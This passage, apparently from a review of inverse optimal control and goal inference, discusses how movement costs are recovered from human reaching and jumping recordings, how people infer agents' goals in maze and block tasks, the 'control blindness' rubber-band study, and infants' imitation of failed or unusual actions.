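4. Compare these movements with the person's average recorded ones. The error here combined the distance between the paths with the difference in their curvature.
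5. In the outer search, change the weights to reduce the error and return to step 3. Stop when no change helps.

One weight can stay fixed at 1 because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the best movement. The outer search took a few hundred rounds, and covering all 20 people required solving about 10,000 inner problems.

The table gives the eight candidates and the share of the total cost that each accounted for, in a typical participant and on average.

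| Candidate cost | What it penalises | Typical participant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Absolute work done by the joint torques | 58% | About 40% |
| Angle acceleration | Squared acceleration of the joint angles | 28% | About 35%, with angle jerk |
| Angle jerk | Squared jerk of the joint angles | About 7% | Included above |
| Hand jerk | Squared jerk of the hand | Small | About 8% |
| Geodesic | Length of the path through joint angles, measured by kinetic energy | Under 1% | About 8% |
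| Torque | Squared torques | None | About 8% |
| Torque change | Squared rate of change of the torques | None | Almost none |
| Effort | Activity of the motor neurons | None | Almost none |

For 15 of the 20 people, the best-fitting cost function was essentially a mixture of energy and joint smoothness. Fitting errors averaged 3.6 centimetres and ranged from 1.7 to 6.5. Two participants moved with unusual variability, and for them the method put no weight on energy and left errors of 6.1 and 6.2 centimetres. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who are not minimising the same cost function. But the largest error was for someone they do not describe as unusual, so a poor fit alone does not identify such people.

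### Weights, contributions and influence

The table shows each cost's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its value for the movement, divided by the total for all the costs. Unlike the contribution, the weight depends on the units. If a researcher switches from radians to degrees, the squared angle acceleration becomes about 3,300 times larger, so its weight must be about 3,300 times smaller to give the same movement. In the typical participant, the geodesic cost had the second-largest weight but contributed less than 1%.

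A cost that contributes a large share of the total may still have little effect on the movement. Suppose every way of reaching the bar takes at least 5 joules, and the most wasteful takes 6. Energy could then make up most of the total cost while having little effect on which movement has the lowest total. A cost's influence depends on how much it changes from one possible movement to another. The best evidence of that influence comes from removing the cost and computing the movements again.

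Berret and colleagues did something close to this by simulating each cost alone and comparing it with a fixed mixture that weighted energy ten times as heavily as angle acceleration. Angle acceleration alone predicted the height of the touch best, with an error of about 5 centimetres, compared with 8 for the mixture, 11 for energy alone and 23 for effort. But for two of the postures it predicted paths that curved the wrong way. Energy alone predicted paths that curved the right way but too strongly, and only the mixture predicted about the right curvature.

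The speed curves were less informative. Minimising the square of the hand's acceleration, jerk or snap (the derivative of jerk) gives a peak speed of 1.5, 1.875 or 2.19 times the average, respectively. In the recordings, this ratio ranged from 1.8 to 2.1 across postures. People also took longer to slow down than to speed up, which neither the mixture nor minimum jerk fully reproduced.

A mixture of eight costs with freely chosen weights will always fit at least as well as any one of them, so a better fit is weak evidence that people combine costs. The 10:1 mixture is a stricter test because Berret and colleagues used the same ratio for every person and posture, although they chose that ratio from the same recordings. In further checks, the mixture accurately predicted reaches to given points and did better than several of the single costs when two people reached for a horizontal bar.

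### Avoiding the inner problem

The two-level method is slow because it recomputes the best movement for every set of weights. A faster method starts from the recorded movement. If a movement is optimal, no small permissible change can lower its total cost, so the weighted gradients of the candidate costs, together with the terms for the constraints, must sum to zero. The researcher inserts the recording into this condition and looks for the weights that bring the sum closest to zero, which is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve almost instantly. The method is often called inverse KKT, after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum.

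The method works well if the recorded movement is exactly optimal for some mixture of the candidate costs, but otherwise the weights can be badly wrong. Suppose a movement consists only of choosing a point on a map. Cost A is the squared distance from (0, 0), and cost B is nine times the squared distance from (10, 0). The point that minimizes the weighted sum lies on the line between these two points, whatever the weights. A person chooses (5, 5), which is not on that line, so no weights make the choice optimal.

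| Method | Weight on A for each unit of weight on B | Predicted choice | Distance from actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 9 | (5, 0) | 5.0 |
| Inverse KKT | 81 | (1, 0) | 6.4 |

The two-level method finds the point on the line nearest to the choice. Inverse KKT minimizes the leftover gradient by giving B almost no weight, because B is so steep that even a small weight on it leaves a large gradient uncancelled.

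Noise also moves a recording away from the set of optimal movements, and taking derivatives amplifies the noise. If a camera records positions 100 times a second with random errors of a tenth of a millimetre, the errors in the unfiltered jerk are about 450 m/s³. By comparison, the jerk of the smoothest possible half-metre reach lasting 0.7 seconds never exceeds 90 m/s³. Filtering reduces the noise but also changes the recorded movement.

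Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite earlier tests in which noise of 0.1 degrees in the joint angles caused large errors in the weights that inverse KKT recovers. They propose a different single-level method, which searches for the weights and the movement together. Like the two-level method, it keeps the computed movement as close as possible to the recording. It requires the computed movement to satisfy the optimality condition exactly, but allows the recording to violate it.

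Bečanović and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm with two joints and five candidate costs, adding noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint. It took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 for the two-level method. The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise. At some noise levels, the movement was nearly right but the weights were wrong. They attribute this to candidate costs so closely correlated that exchanging one for another hardly changes the best movement, and they expect that using several movements instead of one would help.

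The method is therefore more reliable for reconstructing a movement than for identifying its cost. It also leaves out limits on joint angles and forces, which would matter for someone moving as fast or as far as they can. Some movements satisfy the optimality condition without minimising the cost, including those that maximise it. This did not cause problems in the simulations, but a researcher should check the solution by computing the best movement for the recovered weights.

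### Testing the list of costs

No method can find a cost that is missing from its list of candidates. In the map example, no weights bring the prediction within 5 units of the person's choice, which suggests that the person cares about something other than A and B. In *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022) use this distance to test a list of candidates, measuring how far the recording is from the nearest movement that would be optimal under some mixture of them.

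An ordinary search for that movement may stop too early and overstate the distance. They therefore also calculate a lower bound by solving an easier problem whose answer can't exceed the true distance. If the lower bound is larger than the error a researcher can accept, the list is inadequate and searching for weights is pointless.

They tested this on an artificial example with five candidate costs and 100 noisy copies of one observation. The true distance averaged 4.09, and the lower bound was 3.78. The predictions of inverse KKT were 6.98 away, so a researcher using that method alone would have thought the list of candidate costs was much worse than it was. The lower bound requires quadratic costs and linear constraints, so it can't be used with a realistic model of an arm under gravity. The test has also not yet been shown to work on human recordings.

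A list of candidate costs can pass the test without including the right one, because adding candidates never increases the distance and a long enough list can fit any movement. Similarly, Kreindler and Jameson's cross terms made every linear feedback law optimal.

### Costs that change during a movement

The methods so far keep the weights constant throughout a movement. This assumption is doubtful for a jump, because pushing off, flying and landing are quite different tasks. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, recorded 22 people each making 36 standing jumps to targets at 55%, 70% and 85% of their maximum distance. They kept 17 of 40 candidate costs, dropping those that received no weight in early tests. They then applied inverse KKT to a 0.2-second window, moved the window along in steps of 0.05 seconds, and averaged the weights where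 windows overlapped.

During take-off, the largest weights were on the height of the body's centre of mass and on its forward speed relative to the toes. In flight, most of the weight was on the forward speed of the toes. The toes' vertical speed and the body's kinetic energy became important just before landing, and the height of the centre of mass became important again after landing. Longer jumps had less weight on height and more on forward speed.

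Westermann and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the jumps into four groups by their weights alone. Most people's jumps fell mainly into one group. The groups corresponded to visible styles, such as an explosive take-off or a stiff-legged landing, but not to how often people hit the target. The weights therefore capture something stable about how a person jumps, but a numerical summary of a movement can do that without being a cost that the person minimises.

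These weights may not be such a cost. Inverse KKT is sensitive to noise, and Bečanović and colleagues note that researchers who use it seldom check whether the recovered weights would reproduce the movement. The results also depended on the scaling of the candidate costs. Westermann and colleagues divided each cost by its range during the flight, because with other scalings one cost usually received nearly all the weight.

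The weight on the height of the centre of mass is also hard to interpret. Westermann and colleagues define this cost so that it increases with height. Because the method minimises every cost, a larger weight should mean that the jumper stays lower, yet they interpret it as a sign of a higher arc.

The short window can also leave out the goal of the movement. A jumper pushes off to land on the target about half a second later, but a 0.2-second window that covers the take-off ends before the landing, so the method has to explain the push by something inside the window. A weight on forward speed at take-off may therefore stand for the value of landing in the right place. This resembles the earlier ambiguity between immediate and future rewards.

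### Reaching costs from ten trials

Weights that vary over time are harder to estimate because there are more of them. In *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025) reused the bar recordings of two of Berret's participants. They divided each reach into equal sections and gave each section its own weights for seven candidate costs. Their method is a form of maximum-entropy IRL, but it compares the recordings only with the latest movement it has computed, not with every possible alternative.

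1. Start with small, equal weights and compute the best movement.
2. Change the weights so that the recorded reaches become cheaper relative to the computed one.
3. Compute the best movement for the new weights. Keep them if it is closer to the recordings in joint angles and speeds, and otherwise try a smaller change.
4. Repeat until ten successively smaller changes bring no improvement.

They trained the method on ten reaches from each posture. With one set of weights for the whole reach, the average error in the joint angles was 10.4 degrees. Dividing the reach into six sections, each with its own weights, reduced the error to 6.4 degrees, and using eight sections reduced it to 5.6. On the same person's other reaches, and on those of the second person, the error was about 8 degrees. The weights therefore also worked for someone whose reaches were not used in training, although one person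 is very little evidence. Angle acceleration had the most weight at the start and end of the reach, which agrees with Berret and colleagues' finding that joint smoothness matters.

Some of the improvement is expected, because the model has more parameters. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted a weight for each of seven costs in each of eight sections, and did this separately for five postures, which makes 280 weights. A reach lasts about 0.7 seconds, so each section lasts less than a tenth of a second. As the sections become shorter, the cost comes closer to a list of what the arm did, like the reward that gives 1 for whatever action the agent takes. The eight-section weights are useful for predicting a reach from a known posture, but we learn less from them about what people minimise than from Berret and colleagues' single ratio.

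### Noise in the muscles and senses

All of these methods treat a movement as if the person had planned it exactly and the variation between trials were measurement error. But people's commands are noisy, and the noise grows with the command. This can look like a preference. Suppose a hand is a distance x from its target, and a command u moves it by u(1 + cε), where ε is random with mean zero and variance one. If the person cares only about the squared distance left at the end, the expected cost is

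(x + u)² + c²u².

The second term has the form of an effort penalty, although the person does not mind effort. With c = 0.2, the best command covers about 96% of the distance. An observer who ignored the noise would infer an effort weight of 0.04.

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) builds this kind of noise into the demonstrator model. The agent follows optimal feedback control. Its senses are noisy as well as its muscles, so it keeps an estimate of its body's state and acts on that estimate. The observer sees the movement but not the estimate or the motor commands.

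1. Guess the weights in the cost, and compute the best way for the agent to estimate its state and choose its commands.
2. Use the movement so far to calculate how probable each possible estimate is.
3. From this, calculate the probability of the next recorded position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the recording, and multiply the probabilities.
5. Change the weights to make the whole recording more probable, and start again.

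The exact probabilities are too complicated to calculate, so Schultheis and colleagues approximate them with normal distributions. They tested the method on simulated single-joint reaches. The cost function had three weights, for final speed, final acceleration and effort throughout the movement. The table gives the error in the weights on a logarithmic scale for three observers.

| What the observer assumes about noise | Error in the weights |
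|---|---|
| It grows with the command | 0.027 |
| It is constant, at the average level in the simulated reaches | 0.702 |
| Only the part that does not depend on the command exists | 1.766 |

All three cases use the same cost and mechanics, so these differences come entirely from the noise model. The observer in the middle row even receives the average noise level, which nobody would know for a real person without knowing the cost. The method also worked when the observer saw only the hand's position, and it recovered the simulated agent's estimates of its position, speed and acceleration quite accurately.

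Schultheis and colleagues then applied the method to recorded reaches by a rhesus monkey. Simulations with the inferred weights looked much like the real movements, but the monkey's true cost function was unknown, so this shows only that the model can reproduce them. In all the tests, the observer was given the mechanics and the noise characteristics, and the agent's own model of its body was correct. Inverse rational control, by contrast, allows an animal to be wrong about the task. Schultheis and colleagues' method also needs linear mechanics and quadratic costs, so it cannot handle the two-joint arm or the absolute work in Berret and colleagues' mixture.

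### A description of movement or a cost in the brain

A fitted cost can describe movement compactly and predict new movements. With one adjustable ratio and each person's measurements, Berret and colleagues' mixture approximately predicts where people starting from five postures touch the bar and how their paths curve. The description holds only for a given body model, because a wrong value for an arm's mass or friction could distort the weights, as a wrong plant did in the earlier example.

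The fit does not show that the nervous system computes energy and smoothness, because Kalman's inverse problem usually has many answers and the candidate list leaves out most of them. For example, a researcher could add net work to the list, counting work done on the arm as positive and work absorbed by the muscles as negative. For a reach between two fixed resting postures, without friction, net work depends only on the change in the arm's height. As with potential shaping, this term is the same for every possible movement between those postures, so its weight cannot be inferred from recordings of such reaches.

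People may move smoothly for reasons other than minimising a cost. Muscles respond gradually to commands, so even an abrupt command produces a fairly smooth movement. A person may also repeat a movement that worked before without comparing it with alternatives. Berret and colleagues speculate that the hypothalamus, the reticular formation and the spinal cord might regulate how costs are combined, but they recorded only the positions of markers on the arm and head.

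They also concede that a theory in which the brain can combine any costs in any proportions could explain almost every result and might be unfalsifiable. They suggest, for example, that people give less weight to energy when jumping as high as they can. This is plausible, but the new weight is just another measurement unless the theory predicts the change in advance.

Strapping a weight to the forearm would be a harder test. The weight would change the energy a given movement takes but not its angle acceleration, so the mixture, with its ratio unchanged, predicts a particular change in the path. If people's paths changed that way, the cost would at least have held when the plant changed. A fixed quadratic cost would fail a similar test with McRuer's pilots, because the inferred cost weights would have to change with the vehicle.

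## People as observers: how well they infer goals

People recognise a reach for a cup without estimating any weights for energy or jerk, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem they must be assuming something about how agents act. To identify these assumptions, researchers have asked people to guess an agent's goal and compared their answers with the output of programs built on explicit assumptions.

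### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people work out how a roughly rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and then favour the goals that would have produced the actions they saw. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last factor is the prior, and the one before it comes from a model of planning. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each straight step and −√2 for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal. The agent knows the maze and follows the Boltzmann rule with parameter β, so inferring its goal is Bayesian IRL in which each of a few possible destinations defines a candidate reward.

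Suppose an agent has to get past a wall to reach either A or B. It can go round the end of the wall or through a gap in the middle. With β = 1, the probability of each route is proportional to exp(−distance).

| Destination | Distance round the wall | Distance through the gap | Probability of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 0.73 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 0.12 |

The agent goes round. If the observer thought A and B equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. If the observer thought B four times as likely as A, that probability is 61%. For a more careless agent (β = 0.5), equal priors give only 70%.

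If the wall had no gap, the same movement would not help to identify the agent's goal, because the agent would have to go round the wall whichever destination it wanted. People accordingly gave B a much lower probability when the agent went round a wall with a gap than when it went round a solid wall.

Now suppose that the agent, once past the wall, takes a step that brings it one square closer to B and one further from A, when it could have done the reverse. The agent would take this step with probability 0.88 if it wants B and 0.12 if it wants A. An observer who starts with equal priors and assumes a single fixed goal gives B a probability of only 55%, since the detour is still evidence against B. An observer who thinks the agent has a 25% chance of switching goals between moves gives B a probability of 78%.

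### Guessing goals in mazes

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments in which they told participants that they were watching intelligent aliens. In one, 16 people watched 99 clips of aliens moving towards goals marked A, B and C, and rated each goal when the clip stopped. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

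The table shows how well people's average judgements correlated with the predictions of four models. The last model uses only the alien's latest move.

| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
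| The alien wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

For the alien's current goal, the simplest rule did almost as well as the best planning model. The two differed mainly on a few clips in which the latest moves fit goals A and B equally well but the alien had earlier passed up a shortcut to B. On those clips, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were using the whole path.

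Predicting a new route required a different idea of a goal, one that could include stops along the way. If an alien repeatedly made a large detour through the same square from different starting points, people expected it to pass through that square again. A small detour, or one that an obstacle could explain, had much less effect on their predictions. Any path fits some sequence of stops, just as any behaviour fits a reward for exactly that behaviour, so an observer needs a reason not to add a stop for every bend. In the model, stops have a low prior probability, so a detour has to be large or frequent for a stop to be likely.

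People therefore seem to adjust their model of the demonstrator to what they are watching. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the type of goal that best explains all the paths together, and in each experiment the model that gave the clips the highest probability also best matched people's judgements. The best-fitting β varied too, from 0.5 for judgements about earlier goals to 5 for predictions of new routes. People were told in the instructions that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, which may have contributed to the low value.

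These correlations measure how well a model agrees with people, not how often either is right. The experiments also told participants much of what an observer normally has to find out. Participants knew that the aliens were agents, and chose from a list when they had to name a goal.

The expectation that agents move efficiently even seems to influence where people think they saw a hand. In an experiment in *Cues to intention bias action perception toward the most efficient trajectory* (2019), a reaching hand suddenly disappeared and people reported its last position. If the hand was heading straight for an obstacle, they placed it higher than if the way was clear, as though it had begun to rise over the obstacle. If it was following a high arc with nothing in the way, they placed it lower than if there was an obstacle to clear. McDonough and Bach reported a pre-registered online replication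 in *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception* (2023). When an observer infers a goal from a movement, an assumption about the goal may therefore already have distorted how they saw the movement.

### Plans that fail

People regularly make mistakes that put their goals permanently out of reach, such as locking themselves out of the house, but a noisy, far-sighted planner rarely does. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* therefore replaces this planner with an agent that plans only part of the way to its goal. The agent examines a limited number of possible states, heads for a promising one and plans again when it gets there. The limit is random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely.

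The observer's program keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan.

1. Draw the initial goals from the prior.
2. When the agent moves, extend only those plans that have run out or failed to anticipate its present state.
3. Give more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, copy the likely ones and drop the unlikely ones.

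The program assumes that the agent hasn't solved the whole problem in advance, so it doesn't have to do so for every goal. The table compares it with Bayesian IRL on four tasks. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal ranked highest after three quarters of the trajectory, and time is the average per step.

| Task | Possible goals | Accuracy, limited planner | Accuracy, Bayesian IRL | Seconds, limited planner | Seconds, Bayesian IRL |
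|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate on the small taxi task. On the tasks with gems and servers it did no better than chance, largely because its planning calculations had not converged. A version given the trajectories in advance, which could concentrate its computation on the relevant states, was more accurate than the limited planner on all four tasks at this point. The limited planner's main advantage is therefore that it can still do the calculation when there are many states.

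The agents that planned badly in this comparison followed the same planning model that the program assumed, so a separate test in which five people supplied the behaviour is more informative. The program identified their goals 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task.

In the gem task, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. Eight people guessed the agent's goal in ten trajectories, six of which contained detours or failures. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the limited planner's and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even in the version that was given the trajectories in advance.

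In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with more people and more kinds of mistake. In one example, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed. The 18 people in the analysis recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the door, although they could see that it would get stuck. The Boltzmann model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only gem the agent could reach without a key. In another task, an agent stacked blocks to spell "paer", and people inferred that it meant "pear".

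Across all the gem trajectories, the model that allows for mistaken plans and actions had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements. It did slightly worse than a plain noise model when the agent only took a few false steps. People seem to recognise several kinds of mistake, and an observer who allows for only one kind will misread the others.

### Guessing without a list

The observers in these studies chose among three to five goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess what word an agent was spelling with blocks. The answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possible words, depending on the blocks.

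Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people first think of words that complete the letters already stacked, then discard those that would make the agent's moves wasteful. If someone puts I on top of NK, "pink" comes to mind. If they then put T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to move the T again to reach the P.

Each model's score measured how much its guesses overlapped with people's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The proposed two-stage model scored up to 0.35. Using Bayes' rule to compare all the possible words scored 0.31, and completing words without checking the moves scored at most 0.32. Two halves of the human sample scored 0.44 against each other, so the best model still missed much of what people had in common.

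When the early letters suggested the wrong word, people tended to hold on to it longer than the model did when it considered many words at once. People may have been even more reluctant to drop guesses than these results indicate, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 responses, those in which people never changed their guesses or only added new ones. Some of those participants had probably misunderstood the task, but others may not have reconsidered their guesses.

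### The knot and the kangaroos

Unlike the maze experiments, the study by Willett and colleagues measured whether people correctly identified a real person's intention. Two people stand at a whiteboard, each holding a pen inside one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together in the middle. The demonstrator, on the right, moves his pen about. The volunteer, on the left, has been told to keep the knot over a dot in the centre of the board, but viewers do not hear this instruction. They watch for 32 seconds and say what they think it was.

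To keep the knot still, the volunteer has to move the same distance as the demonstrator in the opposite direction. The volunteer's pen therefore traces an upside-down mirror image of whatever the demonstrator draws. Some viewers said that the volunteer had been told to draw a horse, a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the task was to copy the demonstrator, do the opposite, or stop him from drawing something.

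| Study | Viewers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| University open days | 102 | 0 |
| Online survey, first-time viewers | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| Open day, told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 |
| Open day, told to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 |

In the online survey, the video description mentioned the knot because a few people in the earlier study had said they did not see it. Men and younger people were more likely to answer correctly, but profession made no detectable difference.

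Telling people to watch the knot made no detectable difference either. The instruction only partly changed where people looked. On a scale from 0 (none of the time) to 10 (all of it), those told to watch the knot rated their attention to it at 4.8 on average and their attention to the pen at 4.3. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Still, most people who looked at the knot for part of the video failed to see that the volunteer was controlling it.

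Willett and colleagues then told viewers in the first two studies that the volunteer might be keeping the knot over the dot, and showed them the video again. In the online survey, 68% rated the likelihood of this explanation 4 or 5 out of 5. The paper gives 75% for the open days, but the number of people it reports implies a higher share. Many viewers could apparently accept the right answer without having thought of it. However, the researchers didn't suggest a wrong answer for comparison, and viewers might have found "do the opposite of the other person" just as convincing.

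### A model with one goal

Willett and colleagues also built a computer model of the volunteer. It has two control systems, one for the knot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position. Each repeats these steps:

1. Add the demonstrator's pen position, which they measured from the video, to the model's own pen position v. The sum gives the knot's position k.
2. Compare k with a reference position r.
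3. Change v by s × (g(r − k) − v), where g is the gain and s sets how fast the pen responds.

The model has six parameters, r, g and s for each direction, whose values were chosen to best reproduce the volunteer's movements. With these values, it drew nearly the same figure as the volunteer, although it contains no picture and no instruction to mirror anyone. Its pen positions correlated with the real ones at 0.98, and the typical error was about 3% of the range of movement.

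With the reference at the dot, the error was 7%. The best fit put the reference 32 pixels to the left of the dot and 10 pixels away vertically, in a recording where the pen's range was about 155 pixels. Willett and colleagues concluded that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle and lining up the knot and the dot as they appeared from there. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the fit and report no measurement of the volunteer's line of sight. If they are right, an observer who judged the knot's position from the camera would get the volunteer's target slightly wrong.

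The model shows that a goal concerning only the knot is enough to produce the drawing. It does not show that this was the volunteer's only possible goal. If d is the demonstrator's pen position, then k = v + d, and the model's pen settles at

v = (r − d) × g/(1 + g).

Someone who ignored the knot and mirrored the demonstrator's pen about a fixed point could follow the same formula, with the same delay. The fit would be just as good, since in this video the knot moves only when one of the pens does. We know which goal is correct because we know the instruction. An observer who didn't know it would have to apply a disturbance that distinguishes the two goals, such as pulling on the knot with a third band, as in the test for the controlled variable. Someone controlling the knot would resist the pull, while someone mirroring the pen would let the knot move.

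Viewers who answered "do the opposite" had therefore found a rule that predicts the volunteer's movements in the video very well. But they were wrong about the goal, and their rule would fail as soon as someone else pulled on the knot.

### Why mazes are easier

In the maze and block studies, the agent visibly approached its goal, or tried to, and behaved roughly as an observer would expect. The true goal was usually on the list. In the rubber-band video, by contrast, the better the volunteer did, the less the knot moved, and the most conspicuous movement was a side effect that depended on what the demonstrator drew.

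Viewers also had good reason to expect a drawing, since people with pens at a whiteboard are usually writing or drawing. But the video contains more than enough evidence to overcome that expectation. If each pen could move in only eight directions, a volunteer drawing an unrelated picture would move opposite to the demonstrator one time in eight by chance. Four such moves in a row would be 4,096 times as probable if the volunteer were keeping the knot still. An observer who initially thought an unrelated drawing 1,000 times as likely should change their mind after those four moves. This works only if the observer considers keeping the knot still as a possible goal.

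The lack of a list of options is probably only part of the explanation. Willett and colleagues cite two earlier studies of people in tracking tasks, in which most observers chose wrongly even when given a set of possible intentions. Open-ended guessing is also easier when the actions build towards the goal, as in stacking letters, because each step suggests what might come next. A line on a whiteboard suggests pictures but gives no hint of a knot.

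Willett and colleagues call the effect "control blindness" and conclude that people readily mistake the side effects of an action for its purpose. They think psychologists may make the same mistake when they study behaviour without asking what their participants are controlling. They also warn against policies that treat behaviour as a response to environmental triggers, since the demonstrator's pen appears to trigger the volunteer's movements only if the viewer misses the goal.

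The results support the narrower conclusion that viewers of this video usually mistook a side effect for the goal. All three studies used the same 32 seconds of one volunteer doing an unfamiliar task, and the researchers fitted the model to that recording without testing it on another. They acknowledge that the results might be specific to this demonstration and suggest repeating the study with a computer simulation or more complicated equipment. The video was a good way to show that people can make this mistake, but it cannot show how often they make it when they watch someone cook, drive or reach for a cup.

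## Imitation of goals by children and robots

Children too young to say what someone is trying to do can show it by what they copy. Suppose a man tries to hang his coat on a hook, misses and drops it. A child who copied his movement would let go of a coat beside the hook. A child who copied the outcome would put a coat on the floor, perhaps by throwing it there. A child who copied the intended outcome would hang the coat up, although nobody had shown them a coat on the hook. If the man had succeeded, all three children might have hung up their coats, and an observer could not have told what each was copying.

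### Failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, therefore showed some children failed attempts. He tested 40 children aged 18 months with five unfamiliar objects, including a dumbbell that came apart, a loop to hang on a prong, and a string of beads to drop into a cylinder. Ten children saw an adult use each object successfully. Another ten saw the adult try and fail three times with each object, in a slightly different way each time. His hand slipped off the dumbbell, for example, and the beads fell outside the cylinder. The adult did not comment on his failures or look disappointed. Ten more children saw him handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular, and the last ten saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

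| What the child saw | Average number of target acts, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Successful acts | 3.8 |
| Failed attempts | 4.0 |
| Handling only | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

The children who saw only failures completed the acts as often as those who saw successes. They also showed little trial and error, taking 5.1 seconds on average compared with 4.0 seconds for those who saw successes, a difference that was not significant.

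The beads give better evidence of goal inference than the dumbbell. A child who merely copied the outward pull might separate the dumbbell by accident, because the child's hands might not slip. Copying the failed attempt with the beads would leave them on the table, yet nine of the ten children who saw that attempt put the beads in the cylinder. Only five of the 20 children in the two control groups did so.

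Children of this age also copy movements that have no apparent goal. In the handling group, the adult made arbitrary movements such as sliding the loop along the edge of a screen. Nine of the ten children copied at least one of these movements, compared with two of the other 30 children.

In a second experiment, 30 children saw a person's hands slip off the dumbbell, and another 30 saw mechanical pincers make the same movements. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, but only 10% of the second. Rao, Shon and Meltzoff (2007), in *A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots*, add that children did pull it apart after seeing the machine do so, so they were not ignoring the machine. Meltzoff concludes that 18-month-olds understand people, but not inanimate objects, in terms of goals, although one machine and one toy are a narrow basis for such a general claim.

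Some psychologists doubt that the task measures an understanding of intentions. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* reports that children with autism completed failed acts as often as other children, and discusses the possibility that the task partly measures an understanding of desires. A desire for the beads to be in the cylinder is satisfied however they get there, while an intention to put them there requires the person to do it. The distinction matters for theories of how children think, but the outcome to copy is the same under both descriptions.

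### The lamp and the forehead

The means may sometimes be part of the goal. In *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, Meltzoff (1988) tested whether 14-month-olds would remember unusual actions. In one, an adult leaned forward and lit a panel by touching it with his forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants did the same, although they could have used their hands.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, thought the infants might have noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that she used her head because it worked better. The researchers repeated the demonstration with a lamp and 27 infants. For 13 of them, the adult had a blanket loosely round her shoulders and her hands free. For the other 14, she pretended to be cold and held the blanket closed with both hands.

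A week later, nine infants in the hands-free group used their heads, compared with three in the hands-occupied group. These counts give the 69% and 21% quoted in later studies, although the 2001 paper prints 75% and 27%. The infants who did not copy had not simply forgotten the action. Of the 11 such infants in the hands-occupied group, six pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling.

Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants expect people to choose the most efficient action their situation allows. Gergely argues that infants can form this expectation without attributing mental states to people, by relating the action to its outcome and to the constraints on the person. Infants would then have a decision rule and a model of the environment, but no model of the person's beliefs.

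The efficiency account does not easily explain why some infants used their heads when they already knew that the easy method worked. Every infant touched the lamp by hand at least once, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these nine infants wanted to remind the adult of her funny action, or to find out why she had chosen it.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offer a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange, and infants who look at the blanket may pay less attention to what she does with her head. The researchers repeated both conditions and added two more.

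| The adult during the demonstration | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding the blanket, after playing with the infant while wrapped in it | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with red smileys on the table | 8 of 15 |

Once infants were used to the blanket, they copied the head touch as often as when the adult's hands were free. The efficiency account predicts the opposite, because these infants had more time to notice that she could not use her hands. The result with the smileys is weaker evidence because it did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

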